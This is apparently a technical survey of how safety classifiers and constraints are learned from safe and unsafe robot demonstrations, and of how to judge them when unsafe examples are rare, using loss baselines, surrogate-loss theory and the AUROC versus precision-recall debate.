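Sometimes a developer has a few recordings of failures and a larger collection that nobody has checked. Burnwal and colleagues studied this case with 50 unsafe episodes and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some unsafe. They wanted to assign a cost to each step, but the labels applied only to whole episodes.

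An unsafe episode should cost more on average than an unlabelled one, because some of the unlabelled ones are safe. A single comparison is unreliable, since the unlabelled episode may be just as bad. The researchers therefore draw $K$ episodes from each set and compare the average costs $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $S_{\text{unlabelled}}$ of the two groups. The loss for each comparison is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{S_{\text{unsafe}}}+e^{S_{\text{unlabelled}}}}.$$

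A group of $K$ unlabelled episodes contains at least one safe episode with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$, where $\alpha$ is the share of unlabelled episodes that are safe. If half are safe, the probability is 50 percent for a single episode and 99.6 percent for a group of eight. In a swimming task, larger groups produced safer policies until further increases made little difference.

This is the same kind of loss that Qadri and colleagues used, applied to groups of episodes instead of single states. Each comparison uses one group from each set, so the ratio of 50 to 200 doesn't affect the balance, and the developer doesn't have to guess the share of safe episodes. But the loss mainly trains the network to rank episodes, so a filter would also need a threshold. The developer could set it using some of the 50 unsafe episodes, held out of training. Burnwal and colleagues didn't need a threshold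 because they used the costs to decide how strongly a new policy should imitate each unlabelled episode.

Their method produced safer policies than four alternatives, including the one based on the subtraction formula, in three tasks with a speed limit. Results were mixed in three navigation tasks, where their method did best in one and an alternative was safer in another. The data also made the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers took their unsafe episodes from the quarter with the highest true cost and their safe ones from the quarter with the lowest, so the mixture had no borderline cases.

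### Learning only from safe data

One-class methods fit a region around the safe examples and treat everything outside it as unsafe. They need no unsafe examples, so there is no class ratio to choose. The designer instead chooses how tightly the region fits the demonstrations.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes the safe region with a decision tree. The tree repeatedly divides the data along one feature at a time, such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and keeps the intervals where expert data are concentrated. People can read the resulting rules. One rule, learned from recordings of German motorways, sets a minimum distance to the edge of the road.

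A region like this excludes anything the expert had no reason to do, as well as anything dangerous. Baert and colleagues therefore train a new policy under all the rules, count how often it breaks each one, and remove the rules it almost never breaks. Those rules probably cover areas with little reward, so the absence of these areas from the demonstrations isn't evidence of danger. In a small navigation example, this pruning left one rule, which described the actual obstacle. It depends on the same evidence as inverse constraint learning, namely what an agent seeking reward would do and the expert doesn't.

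Pruning did not remove every doubtful rule. One motorway rule would move a car into the lane to its left whenever that lane was clear for a long way in front and behind. German drivers normally keep right, so the rule probably reflects a coincidence in the data.

The learned constraints depend heavily on what the expert was doing. The researchers learned constraints from a robot that pushed a box and applied them to the same type of robot when it only had to reach a goal. The cost from real violations fell from 27.9 to 4.5, but the reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5, so the robot was safer mainly because it achieved almost nothing. Constraints learned from the goal task were too loose for pushing and roughly doubled the cost there, from 26.2 to 54.5.

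Deeper trees fit the demonstrations more closely and are more restrictive. Baert and colleagues found that deeper trees often reduced violations but could also reduce the reward. Safe data alone is not enough to choose the tree's depth, because measuring how many dangers the classifier misses requires unsafe examples. Held-out demonstrations show only how often it raises false alarms on expert behaviour.

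### Imagining better-paid behaviour

Training a reward-seeking agent usually involves letting it break the rules, at least in a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid this in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* by generating the violations in a learned model. They train a network on safe demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to the expert's actions, and use the network to predict where the altered actions would lead.

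The method treats the altered actions as unsafe if they would yield more reward than the expert's. To make the comparison fair, it runs the expert's actions through the same network and adds an estimate of the reward still to come after the stretch ends. The researchers prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, at least one step in the higher-reward sequence must break the constraint.

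The loss raises the average danger score over the whole sequence, so it also raises the scores of any safe steps in it. This is a milder form of the problem caused by copying an episode's label to every step. Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the states in the selected sequences were unsafe, which limits this effect.

A second part of the loss uses the demonstrations directly. If an expert could get more reward by moving slightly to the left but doesn't, something is probably blocking the way, and the boundary should be there. The training objective multiplies each part by its own coefficient. Both parts are averages, so changing the coefficients shifts the balance between them, but generating more sequences doesn't. The researchers list having to choose these coefficients for each environment as a limitation.

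In four simulated mazes, the new method identified the unsafe regions more accurately than an earlier method that had additional data from policies that could break the rules. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for the earlier one. This measurement counted the 15 percent of positions with the highest scores as unsafe for every method, so it reflects how well each method ranked positions, but does not show whether it would have found a good threshold by itself.

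The researchers also used the learned constraints to plan routes. The share of time steps the robot spent inside an obstacle fell from 17.4 to 4.2 percent in one maze and from 20.9 to 9.3 percent in another. Even with the true constraint, the share in the second maze was 6 percent, because the robot cut corners while following its route. In five tasks with more complex simulated robots, violations fell by 35 to 97 percent, although the robots earned less reward in three of the tasks.

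### When the classifier recognises how a failure was made

Constructed failures can differ from recorded safe behaviour in ways unrelated to danger. Zhang and colleagues take their safe examples from recordings and their unsafe ones from a network's predictions. These predictions contain errors, especially far from the demonstrations, and a classifier could reduce its loss by learning to recognise those errors. The simulator measured violations against the true rules, so the fall in violations suggests that their constraints captured more than prediction errors.

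The risk is greater with camera images. If all the failures come from a simulator and all the safe examples from a real robot, a classifier can separate the classes perfectly by the lighting. Generating more failures would balance the classes without making the classifier any better at detecting real failures. A test set made the same way would not reveal the problem.

Simple rules for generating failures can also produce wrong labels. Yang and Sibai compared their method with one that simulates actions the expert would be unlikely to take and labels the resulting states unsafe. On the pendulum, many of these states were next to safe expert states, because an unlikely action doesn't move the pendulum far in one step. They also tested a method that labels the outermost expert states unsafe. On the quadrotor, these two methods led to collision rates of 66 and 75 percent, compared with 17 percent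 for Yang and Sibai's method.

A developer who has a suitable simulator can avoid wrong labels by using it to check each constructed example, as Pham and colleagues did when they tested which moves in their maze would hit something. The examples will still carry traces of how they were made, but the developer can put the same traces into both classes. Zhang and colleagues already run the expert's original actions through their prediction network, so they could add the results to the safe class. The network's errors would then appear in both classes and be less useful for telling them apart. A developer can also test an existing classifier by running safe recordings through the generating process. If the classifier labels many of the results unsafe, it has probably learned to recognise the process.

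## Does a falling training loss mean better separation of safe and unsafe behaviour?

A falling training loss does not necessarily mean that the classifier is separating safe and unsafe behaviour better. When unsafe examples are rare, the loss can fall because the classifier has become more confident about safe examples or has learned how rare unsafe ones are. A low enough loss limits the total number of errors, but a loss pooled over both classes only weakly limits how many unsafe examples the classifier misses. The general theorems linking loss to error are of little use for a network that is still training or too simple for its task. A developer therefore has to measure how closely changes in the loss match changes in separation.

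### How the loss can fall while misses rise

When 5 percent of the examples are unsafe, the pooled loss is 0.95 times the mean loss on safe examples plus 0.05 times the mean loss on unsafe ones. The pooled loss can therefore fall even if the mean loss on unsafe examples rises by almost 19 times as much as the mean loss on safe examples falls.

The table shows invented numbers for 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples at three checkpoints (copies of the classifier saved during training). At each checkpoint, the classifier gives the same danger estimate to all the safe examples and the unsafe ones it misses, and a higher estimate to the unsafe ones it catches. The loss is cross-entropy, and the threshold is one half.

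| Checkpoint | Estimate, safe and missed | Estimate, caught | Mean loss, safe | Mean loss, unsafe | Pooled loss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.650 | 0.371 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 1.135 | 0.157 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.030 | 2.146 | 0.136 | 60% |

The pooled loss falls by 63 percent while the miss rate triples. All of the improvement comes from safe examples that the classifier already labelled correctly at the first checkpoint. Changing the threshold would not fix the third checkpoint, because the missed examples have the same estimate as the safe ones. The average of the two class means rises from 0.50 to 1.09, so a developer tracking it would have noticed the problem.

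Gradient descent can favour the common class in this way. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) finds that, under strong imbalance, training on the total loss stays close to the path of training on the common class alone. In most of the parameter space, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the common class's loss. The rare class's features improve mainly in the small remaining region, which training may reach only later. Stopping when the total loss levels off may end training before it reaches that region.

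The loss can also change when the proportion of unsafe examples changes. Suppose a classifier has a mean loss of 0.1 on safe examples and 1.0 on unsafe ones. Its mean loss over all examples is 0.145 when 5 percent are unsafe and 0.109 when 1 percent are. In reinforcement learning, a policy that learns to avoid danger produces fewer unsafe examples, so the classifier's loss can fall even if the classifier does not change.

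### The loss of a constant guess

A loss value means little until the developer knows what a classifier that ignores its input would get. If the unsafe share is $\pi$, the best constant estimate is $\pi$ itself, and its cross-entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\pi\ln\pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi).$$

This is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how uncertain they are when the state is unknown. It is 0.199 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at a 5 percent unsafe share, 0.069 at the drones' ratio of 76 to one, and 0.008 at a 0.1 percent unsafe share. At 0.1 percent, even a cross-entropy of 0.01 is worse than that of a constant guess.

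Class weights change this baseline. With inverse-frequency weights, the best constant estimate is one half. Its loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ for any unsafe share if the weights average one across the examples, but other scalings give different values. With 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples, the class-mean loss adds the two class averages, so the same estimate has a loss of 1.386. A weight of 19 on the unsafe class and 1 on the safe class gives 1.317. These three schemes have the same best classifier, but their loss curves start at different heights.

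In the running example, where safe scores average 0 and unsafe scores average 2, the ideal unweighted classifier and the ideal classifier under inverse-frequency weights rank every state identically, but their losses differ. The unweighted classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.118. The weighted classifier has a weighted loss of 0.356, which is three times as high and exceeds the unweighted loss of a constant guess.

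### The share of uncertainty removed

Dividing by the baseline puts the loss on a common scale:

$$\text{share of label uncertainty removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}}{H(Y)}.$$

A classifier that always predicts the true class share scores 0, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The ideal unweighted classifier in the running example scores $1 - 0.118/0.199$, or about 0.41.

The formula requires an unweighted loss, because $H(Y)$ describes the labels in their actual proportions. The loss should also be measured on held-out data, since a network that has memorised its training labels may not reduce uncertainty about the labels of new data. $H(Y)$ should be calculated from the unsafe share of the held-out recordings.

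The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. The classifier trained with inverse-frequency weights has an unweighted loss of 0.356, so the formula gives −79 percent. Subtracting $\ln 19$ from its log-odds corrects the inflated probabilities and restores the 41 percent, so the negative figure was not due to poor separation.

Calibration also reverses the ranking of the three invented checkpoints. Before calibration, they remove −87, 21 and 31 percent of the uncertainty, so the classifier appears to improve. If the developer replaces each estimate with the actual share of unsafe examples among those that received it, the figures become 72, 51 and 32 percent. The first checkpoint separated the classes best but overestimated the danger of safe examples. With real data, the developer should fit this correction on recordings separate from those used to measure the loss.

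### A limit on errors from the hinge loss

The hinge loss gives a direct limit on the error rates. Let $s$ be the danger score, $\delta$ the margin and zero the threshold. A missed unsafe example has $s \le 0$, so its loss $\delta - s$ is at least $\delta$. A false alarm has $s > 0$, so its loss $\delta + s$ is more than $\delta$. Every other loss is at least zero. Averaging within each class and adding the results gives

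$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false alarm rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{class-mean loss}}{\delta}.$$

A class-mean loss of $0.3\delta$ therefore guarantees that the two rates sum to at most 30 percent, so the balanced error (their average) is at most 15 percent. A loss above $\delta$ guarantees nothing useful, since labelling everything safe already gives a sum of 100 percent.

The same argument, applied to the pooled loss, gives an upper limit on the share of all examples that the classifier gets wrong. Dividing that limit by the unsafe share gives a limit on the miss rate, which is 20 times weaker when 5 percent of examples are unsafe. For example, suppose every safe example scores $-\delta$ and every unsafe one scores exactly zero. The classifier then misses every unsafe example, but the pooled loss is only $0.05\delta$, while the class-mean loss is $\delta$.

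In that case a lower threshold would catch all the unsafe examples. If they scored $-\delta$, like the safe ones, no threshold would separate the two, and the pooled loss would still be only $0.1\delta$.

Cross-entropy gives a similar limit on the miss rate, with $\ln 2$ in place of $\delta$, because a missed unsafe example has an estimate of at most one half. This limit can be very loose. In the running example with inverse-frequency weights, the mean loss on unsafe examples is 0.356, so the limit is 51 percent, but the actual miss rate is 16 percent. Without weights, the mean loss is 1.606 and the limit is 232 percent, which doesn't constrain the miss rate at all.

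These limits apply only to the examples on which the developer measured the loss, so a training loss of zero rules out errors only on the training set.

### The hinge limit in a power grid

Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, use a limit of this kind for a simulated electricity grid. Three controllers operate devices that move power between parts of the grid, and an action is safe if every voltage stays within 3 percent of its nominal value. A classifier scores the controllers' combined action, with a positive score meaning safe. It is trained with a pooled hinge loss and a margin of 1. If the score is too low, a second set of policies supplies a substitute action.

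An unsafe action that the classifier scores as safe has a hinge loss of at least 1. If every executed action scores as safe, the probability of executing an unsafe one is therefore at most the expected hinge loss. The pooled loss is suitable here because the grid operator wants to know how often voltages will leave their limits, rather than what share of dangerous proposals the classifier catches. This bound guarantees a violation rate of at most 0.05 percent only if the expected loss is 0.0005 or lower.

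The argument assumes that substitute actions always score as safe, but the system executes them without checking their scores. If a substitute is unsafe and the classifier would have scored it as unsafe, the voltage violation happens even though the classifier made no mistake, and the loss on that action can be zero.

Hussain and colleagues also use the converged validation loss in place of the true expected loss over executed actions. They don't account for sampling error, and a validation loss measured under one policy may not hold for a later one. During training, the classifier's loss fell, rose for a while as substitute actions led the grid into states the classifier had not been trained on, then fell again.

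The paper also gives a formula for unsafe actions that score as safe by a wide margin $m$. Such an action has a loss of at least $1+m$, so the probability that an action is both unsafe and scored at least $m$ is at most the expected loss divided by $1+m$. Hussain and colleagues instead apply this bound to the probability of such a score *given* that the action is unsafe, which doesn't follow. Suppose 1 percent of executed actions are unsafe, all with a score of 1, and the rest have zero loss. The expected loss is 0.02 and the bound at $m = 1$ is 1 percent, but the conditional probability is 100 percent.

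Violations occurred in about two of the 3,840 time steps tested, or 0.05 percent. This is a good result for the whole system, but it doesn't test the limit closely, since the controllers had also learned to avoid unsafe actions and can run without the classifier.

### Loss and accuracy in the maze

The violation-and-satisfaction loss of Pham and colleagues has no margin, so an unsafe action that lies 0.01 inside the nearest limit adds only 0.01 to the loss. The loss can therefore be close to zero even if the network allows every unsafe action, as long as each one is only slightly inside the limits.

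To test the connection, Pham and colleagues counted how many safe demonstrations satisfied the predicted limits and how many unsafe ones violated them after each pass through the data. They plotted the resulting accuracy next to the training loss and concluded that the loss was a "representative proxy" for learning constraints.

This supports treating a falling loss as a sign of better separation in one maze, with batches that contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The paper reports accuracy on the demonstrations and mentions no held-out set, so the comparison can't show whether the classifier learned a general distinction or memorised the examples. Unsafe examples made up 69 percent of the data, so if the accuracy pools both classes, a classifier that labelled every example unsafe would score 69 percent.

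Pham and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment gives better evidence that the learned constraints carried over to new states. An agent that used the constraints started with higher rewards because it had fewer collisions, and also finished with higher rewards. They didn't measure whether a lower loss produced fewer collisions, which would have required running the agent with constraints from several checkpoints.

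### When the lowest loss gives the best classifier

Statisticians have worked out when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the error rate. Let the excess error be the gap between a classifier's error rate and the lowest rate that any classifier could reach, and define the excess loss in the same way. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that

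$$\psi(\text{excess error}) \le \text{excess loss},$$

where the function $\psi$ depends on the loss. For a suitable loss, driving the excess loss to zero also drives the excess error to zero. A convex loss is suitable exactly when it has a well-defined slope at a score of zero and that slope favours the correct label. Hinge and cross-entropy both pass this test.

Minimising a loss that looks reasonable can fail to separate safe states from dangerous ones. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals $e^{-2a}$ when the predicted label is wrong and $e^{-a}$ when it is right, where $a$ is the score, signed so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. This loss penalises mistakes steeply, but it has a kink at zero. As a result, the best score is exactly zero for any state whose probability of danger is between one third and two thirds, so minimising the loss doesn't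 determine that state's label.

For the hinge loss with a margin of 1, $\psi$ leaves its input unchanged, so the excess error is at most the excess loss. For cross-entropy, the theorem limits the excess error to about the square root of twice the excess loss, which is a much weaker bound. In the running example, the lowest possible error rate is 4.05 percent, and labelling everything safe gives 5 percent. The theorem rules out an error rate that high only if the cross-entropy is within about 0.00005 of its minimum of 0.118.

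For a safety classifier, a low error rate usually matters less than a low balanced error or a low total error weighted by how bad each mistake is. Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended the theorem to mistakes that are weighted unequally. For convex losses, the test again concerns the slopes at a score of zero. If a miss counts *k* times as much as a false alarm, the loss on unsafe examples must be *k* times as steep there as the loss on safe ones. Weighting the unsafe class by *k* achieves this.

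The condition also shows a drawback of rescaling scores. Halving the score of each unsafe example inside the loss moved the boundary away from unsafe examples in a network that separates its training data, but it also halves the slope of their loss at zero. If the classes overlap and the model is flexible enough to reach the minimum, the loss therefore gives a miss half the weight of a false alarm and moves the boundary toward the unsafe examples. Doubling the weight of the unsafe class makes the two errors count equally again.

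For balanced error, the cost ratio is the class ratio, which the developer must estimate from the data. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues proved that, even with this estimate, two common methods reach the best balanced error as the data grow without limit (*On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, 2013). One minimises a loss balanced by the observed class sizes, and the other estimates probabilities and then chooses a threshold from the data.

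Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal's *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures* gives another proof for the threshold method, where the best threshold is the unsafe share. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones and that no cluster of states has a probability exactly at the threshold.

### Unfinished training and models that are too simple

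These theorems have three limits. Bartlett and colleagues set aside the errors that come from a finite sample and a restricted set of models, to isolate the effect of the surrogate. The inequality holds for a half-trained classifier, but using it requires the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows for real recordings. It also gives only an upper bound on the excess error, so the actual error can rise while the loss falls, as in the table of invented checkpoints.

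A smaller unsafe share also requires a larger sample. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) notes that the earlier asymptotic results keep the rare class's share fixed while the dataset grows. It cites a bound, for a variant of balanced error, containing a term that scales as $1/(\pi\sqrt{n})$, where $\pi$ is the rare class's share and $n$ is the number of examples. If the unsafe share falls from 5 to 0.5 percent, keeping this term the same takes 100 times as many examples.

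If a model is too simple, the classifier with the lowest loss can be a poor one, even when the classes have equal weight. Suppose the only feature is a robot's position $x$, and the score is a straight-line function of $x$. All safe examples are at 0, 90 percent of unsafe ones are at 1, and the other 10 percent are at −20. The loss is the class-mean hinge loss with a margin of 1.

| Score | Loss, safe | Mean loss, unsafe | Class-mean loss | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
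|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x - 1$ | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 10% | 0% |
| $-0.1x - 1$ | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 90% | 0% |

The second classifier has the lowest loss possible for a straight line. It catches only the few failures at −20, because missing them by a wide margin would add more to the loss than narrowly missing all the others does. Training that started from the first classifier would more than halve the loss while raising the miss rate from 10 to 90 percent.

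Newer theory accounts for the restricted set of models. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) and *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) both object that the older guarantee is asymptotic and assumes that the classifier can be any function. They prove $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, which compare a classifier with the best one in $\mathcal{H}$, the set of classifiers the chosen model can represent. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) describes these bounds as strictly stronger than the older guarantee.

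The bounds contain an extra term, which is the gap between the best error of a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ and the average error if the model could choose a different classifier for each state. In the straight-line example, choosing separately for each position would remove all the loss, while a single line has a loss of at least 1.89. When this gap is large, a low excess loss within $\mathcal{H}$ guarantees little. A developer with a real network usually doesn't know the gap or the lowest reachable loss.

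### How to test the loss against errors

Theory rarely settles whether a lower loss goes with fewer errors, so the developer can test this on their own classifier and data. The test needs held-out recordings with enough unsafe examples and has five steps.

1. **Plot the mean loss of each class separately**, on both training and held-out data. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) splits the loss by class but divides each part by the size of the whole dataset, so that the parts add up to the pooled loss. For a plot, it is better to divide by the size of the class. In the table of checkpoints, the unsafe class's contribution to the pooled loss rises only from 0.03 to 0.11, which is easy to overlook, while its mean rises from 0.65 to 2.15.

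2. **Draw the constant guess as a horizontal line** on the plot of the total loss, using the same weights and scale. A curve that levels off near this line shows that the classifier has learned little more than the class ratio.

3. **Save checkpoints from several training runs**, with different random starting points and different class weights. Then compute one common loss for all of them on the held-out data, such as the class-mean loss, since the training losses under different weights aren't comparable. Record the balanced error of each checkpoint too, with a threshold chosen in the same way each time on separate recordings.

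4. **Compute the rank correlation between loss and balanced error.** Order the $m$ checkpoints by loss and again by balanced error, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint $i$. Without ties, the correlation is
$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$
It is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if they are opposite. For the three invented checkpoints, it is −1 with the pooled loss and 1 with the average of the class means.

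5. **Repeat the training with shuffled labels**, keeping the number of unsafe examples the same. A large network may still reach a low training loss by memorising, but its balanced error on correctly labelled held-out data should stay near 50 percent. If the training loss falls almost as low as it did with the true labels, a low value is not evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise danger.

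The correlation between loss and error can be misleadingly high if all the checkpoints come from one run, because both tend to fall early in training even when the loss is a poor guide to the error. Comparing checkpoints from different runs after the same number of steps avoids this. The developer can also compute the correlation for only the last part of training, since the final checkpoint is usually chosen from there.

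Sampling error makes it hard to rank checkpoints with similar miss rates. With 50 held-out unsafe examples and a true miss rate of 20 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Two checkpoints with miss rates of 18 and 22 percent could easily rank in the opposite order on another set of recordings. The estimate is even less certain if the 50 examples are frames from only a few spills.

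Developers can also use shuffling to check whether the held-out set is independent of the training set. They shuffle the labels across whole episodes before splitting the data, then measure held-out errors against the shuffled labels. No classifier should then have a balanced error much below 50 percent. If one does, frames from the same episode are probably in both the training and held-out sets, and the classifier has learned to recognise the episodes. In that case, the held-out loss with the true labels also underestimates the loss on new episodes.

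## How should separation be measured on held-out behaviour?

When unsafe examples are rare, no single measure is enough. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks held-out unsafe examples above safe ones, and the miss rate at a tolerable false alarm rate measures how well it would work in practice. The share of alarms that are correct also matters, but it depends on how common unsafe states are in deployment. These figures are reliable only if the test set contains enough independent unsafe episodes, none of them used in training.

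### Five measures of one classifier

In the running example, safe scores average 0 and unsafe scores average 2. Training without class weights on 19 safe examples per unsafe one puts the cutoff at 2.47. The table gives this classifier's results on three test sets that differ only in their unsafe share:

| Measure | 50% unsafe | 5% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% | 96.0% | 99.3% |
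| Accuracy of labelling everything safe | 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Miss rate at a 1% false alarm rate | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Precision-recall area of a constant score | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Accuracy rises as unsafe examples get rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the threshold, so a low value can mean either that the classifier ranks examples poorly or that the threshold is poorly chosen.

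AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, measures only ranking. The curve plots the share of unsafe examples caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold, including many that would be useless in practice. For a more practical figure, the developer can choose the highest false alarm rate that operators would accept, find the threshold that produces it on separate safe recordings, and count the unsafe examples missed. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, this classifier misses 63 percent of unsafe examples despite its AUROC of 0.92.

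The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, the share of unsafe examples caught. The area under it is the average precision across all levels of recall. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) notes that a constant score has an area equal to the unsafe share. An area of 0.06 is 60 times this baseline when 0.1 percent of examples are unsafe, but only 1.2 times the baseline when 5 percent are.

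### The dispute over precision-recall area

Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that precision is an intuitive measure on imbalanced data. *VAE-Inf* (2026) adds that the common class can dominate AUROC, so AUROC may hardly change even when a classifier gets much better at finding rare examples.

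Adding more safe examples of the same kind would not change AUROC, but some improvements that matter when unsafe states are rare barely change it either. Suppose 0.1 percent of states are unsafe and a classifier catches 80 percent of them with a 1 percent false alarm rate. About 7 percent of its alarms are correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent while catching the same share of unsafe states raises that figure to 44 percent, but it raises AUROC by less than 0.01 if the rest of the curve stays the same.

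*Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting connections in networks, also recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for imbalanced test sets. For almost every dataset, this metric and AUROC ranked the methods less similarly when the test set was imbalanced.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the idea that imbalance is a reason to prefer the precision-recall area. They write both measures as averages over the unsafe examples. Put the threshold at the score $t$ of a random unsafe example. Let $F(t)$ be the false alarm rate there, $A(t)$ the share of all examples above the threshold, and $\pi$ the unsafe share. Then

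$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right].$$

The ROC area and the precision-recall area both penalise safe examples that score above unsafe ones. The precision-recall area divides the penalty by the share of examples that score above the threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so mistakes among the highest scores count most.

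For example, a classifier might rank ten states from most to least dangerous and place the only two unsafe ones second and tenth. Swapping the top two states or the bottom two corrects one misordered pair and raises AUROC from 0.44 to 0.50. The top swap raises the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.35 to 0.60, while the bottom swap raises it only to 0.36.

McDermott and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are the more serious error, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. When misses are more serious, they recommend AUROC, because the threshold will be low and the important mistakes are among the low scores. Misses are usually the more serious error for safety classifiers.

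Two hypothetical classifiers, tested on 950 safe and 50 unsafe examples, show how much this can matter. Classifier A scores half of the unsafe examples above every safe one but cannot distinguish the other half from safe examples. Classifier B scores every unsafe example above exactly three quarters of the safe ones.

| | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate at 25% false alarms |
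|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.75 | 0.56 | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| Classifier B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 100% | 0% |

A has a much larger area under the precision-recall curve than B. But B can catch all 50 unsafe examples with about 238 false alarms, whereas A misses 25 of them unless it also raises false alarms. B is therefore better if a miss is more than about 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Their AUROC is the same, so the developer needs the miss rates to choose between them.

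McDermott and colleagues also prove that, for a classifier with accurate probabilities on the lower-risk group, the precision-recall area can favour improvements in groups with more positive examples. They simulated two groups, with positive shares of 5 and 1 percent, and repeatedly picked the best of several random reorderings of the scores. Picking by precision-recall area made the ranking worse in the 1 percent group, while picking by AUROC improved it in both. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar shares, but matched the prediction where the shares differed more. A developer who pools recordings from a risky site and a quiet one, then selects by precision-recall area, could therefore choose a classifier that performs poorly on the quiet site.

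Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) also defend AUROC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, using simulations and a case study in biology. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) objects that the area under the precision-recall curve mixes separation with usefulness. This area ignores correctly cleared cases, which amounts to an unstated assumption about how serious errors are.

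*meval* (2025), a software toolbox, can replace precision and recall with "gains" over the baseline. The precision gain equals one minus the ratio of the false alarm rate to the share of unsafe examples caught, so it doesn't depend on what proportion of the data is unsafe, although the recall gain still does.

AUROC seems better than precision-recall curves for comparing how well safety classifiers rank examples. Advocates of precision-recall curves are right that operators need to know what fraction of alarms will be correct, but developers can calculate that from the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of unsafe examples expected in use.

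### Hot wax and missing information

A classifier can also score badly because its input lacks the necessary information. In another experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A colour camera can show that the wax has melted, while an infrared camera shows how hot it is.

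The researchers trained linear probes on encoded images to predict whether the wax was too hot, then tested them on separate recordings. The last column is the share of label uncertainty removed, the measure that compares cross-entropy with that of a constant guess:

| Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Infrared | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
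| Both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |

The colour probe is probably no more accurate than labelling every image safe, even though its accuracy looks respectable. If all the probes used the same test images, the infrared probe's figures imply that at most about 13 percent of those images were unsafe, so labelling them all safe would be at least 87 percent accurate. The same calculation implies that the colour probe caught only about a third of the unsafe images. The infrared probe had an advantage because the researchers derived the labels from the infrared images.

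Changing the class weights can't make up for missing temperature data, because a hot pan and a cooler one that look identical get the same score at any weight. The robot's safety filter used a class-mean loss, but with colour images alone the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With both cameras, it lifted the pan every time.

In a test of predictions 16 steps ahead, the colour-only classifier missed 18 percent of unsafe outcomes and raised false alarms on 17 percent of safe ones. With both cameras, the miss rate was 20 percent and the false alarm rate was 0.4 percent. The lack of information therefore led to false alarms here, but it led mostly to misses in the linear probe. Equal weights may explain the difference, although this classifier also had earlier frames to work with.

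The researchers also trained a third world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, so that the robot needed only a colour camera during operation. Its encoded images removed only 15 percent of the uncertainty, but its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter usually acted too early, and at widely varying temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was. Testing the classifier on single images would have missed this improvement, so the developer should also test the complete filter.

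### When safe and unsafe cases share a representation

The encoder may discard relevant information that the camera captured. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) measures how often safe and unsafe cases end up with similar representations. It groups similar encoded state-action pairs into cells, then calculates the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block at least this share of safe transitions to block every recorded unsafe one.

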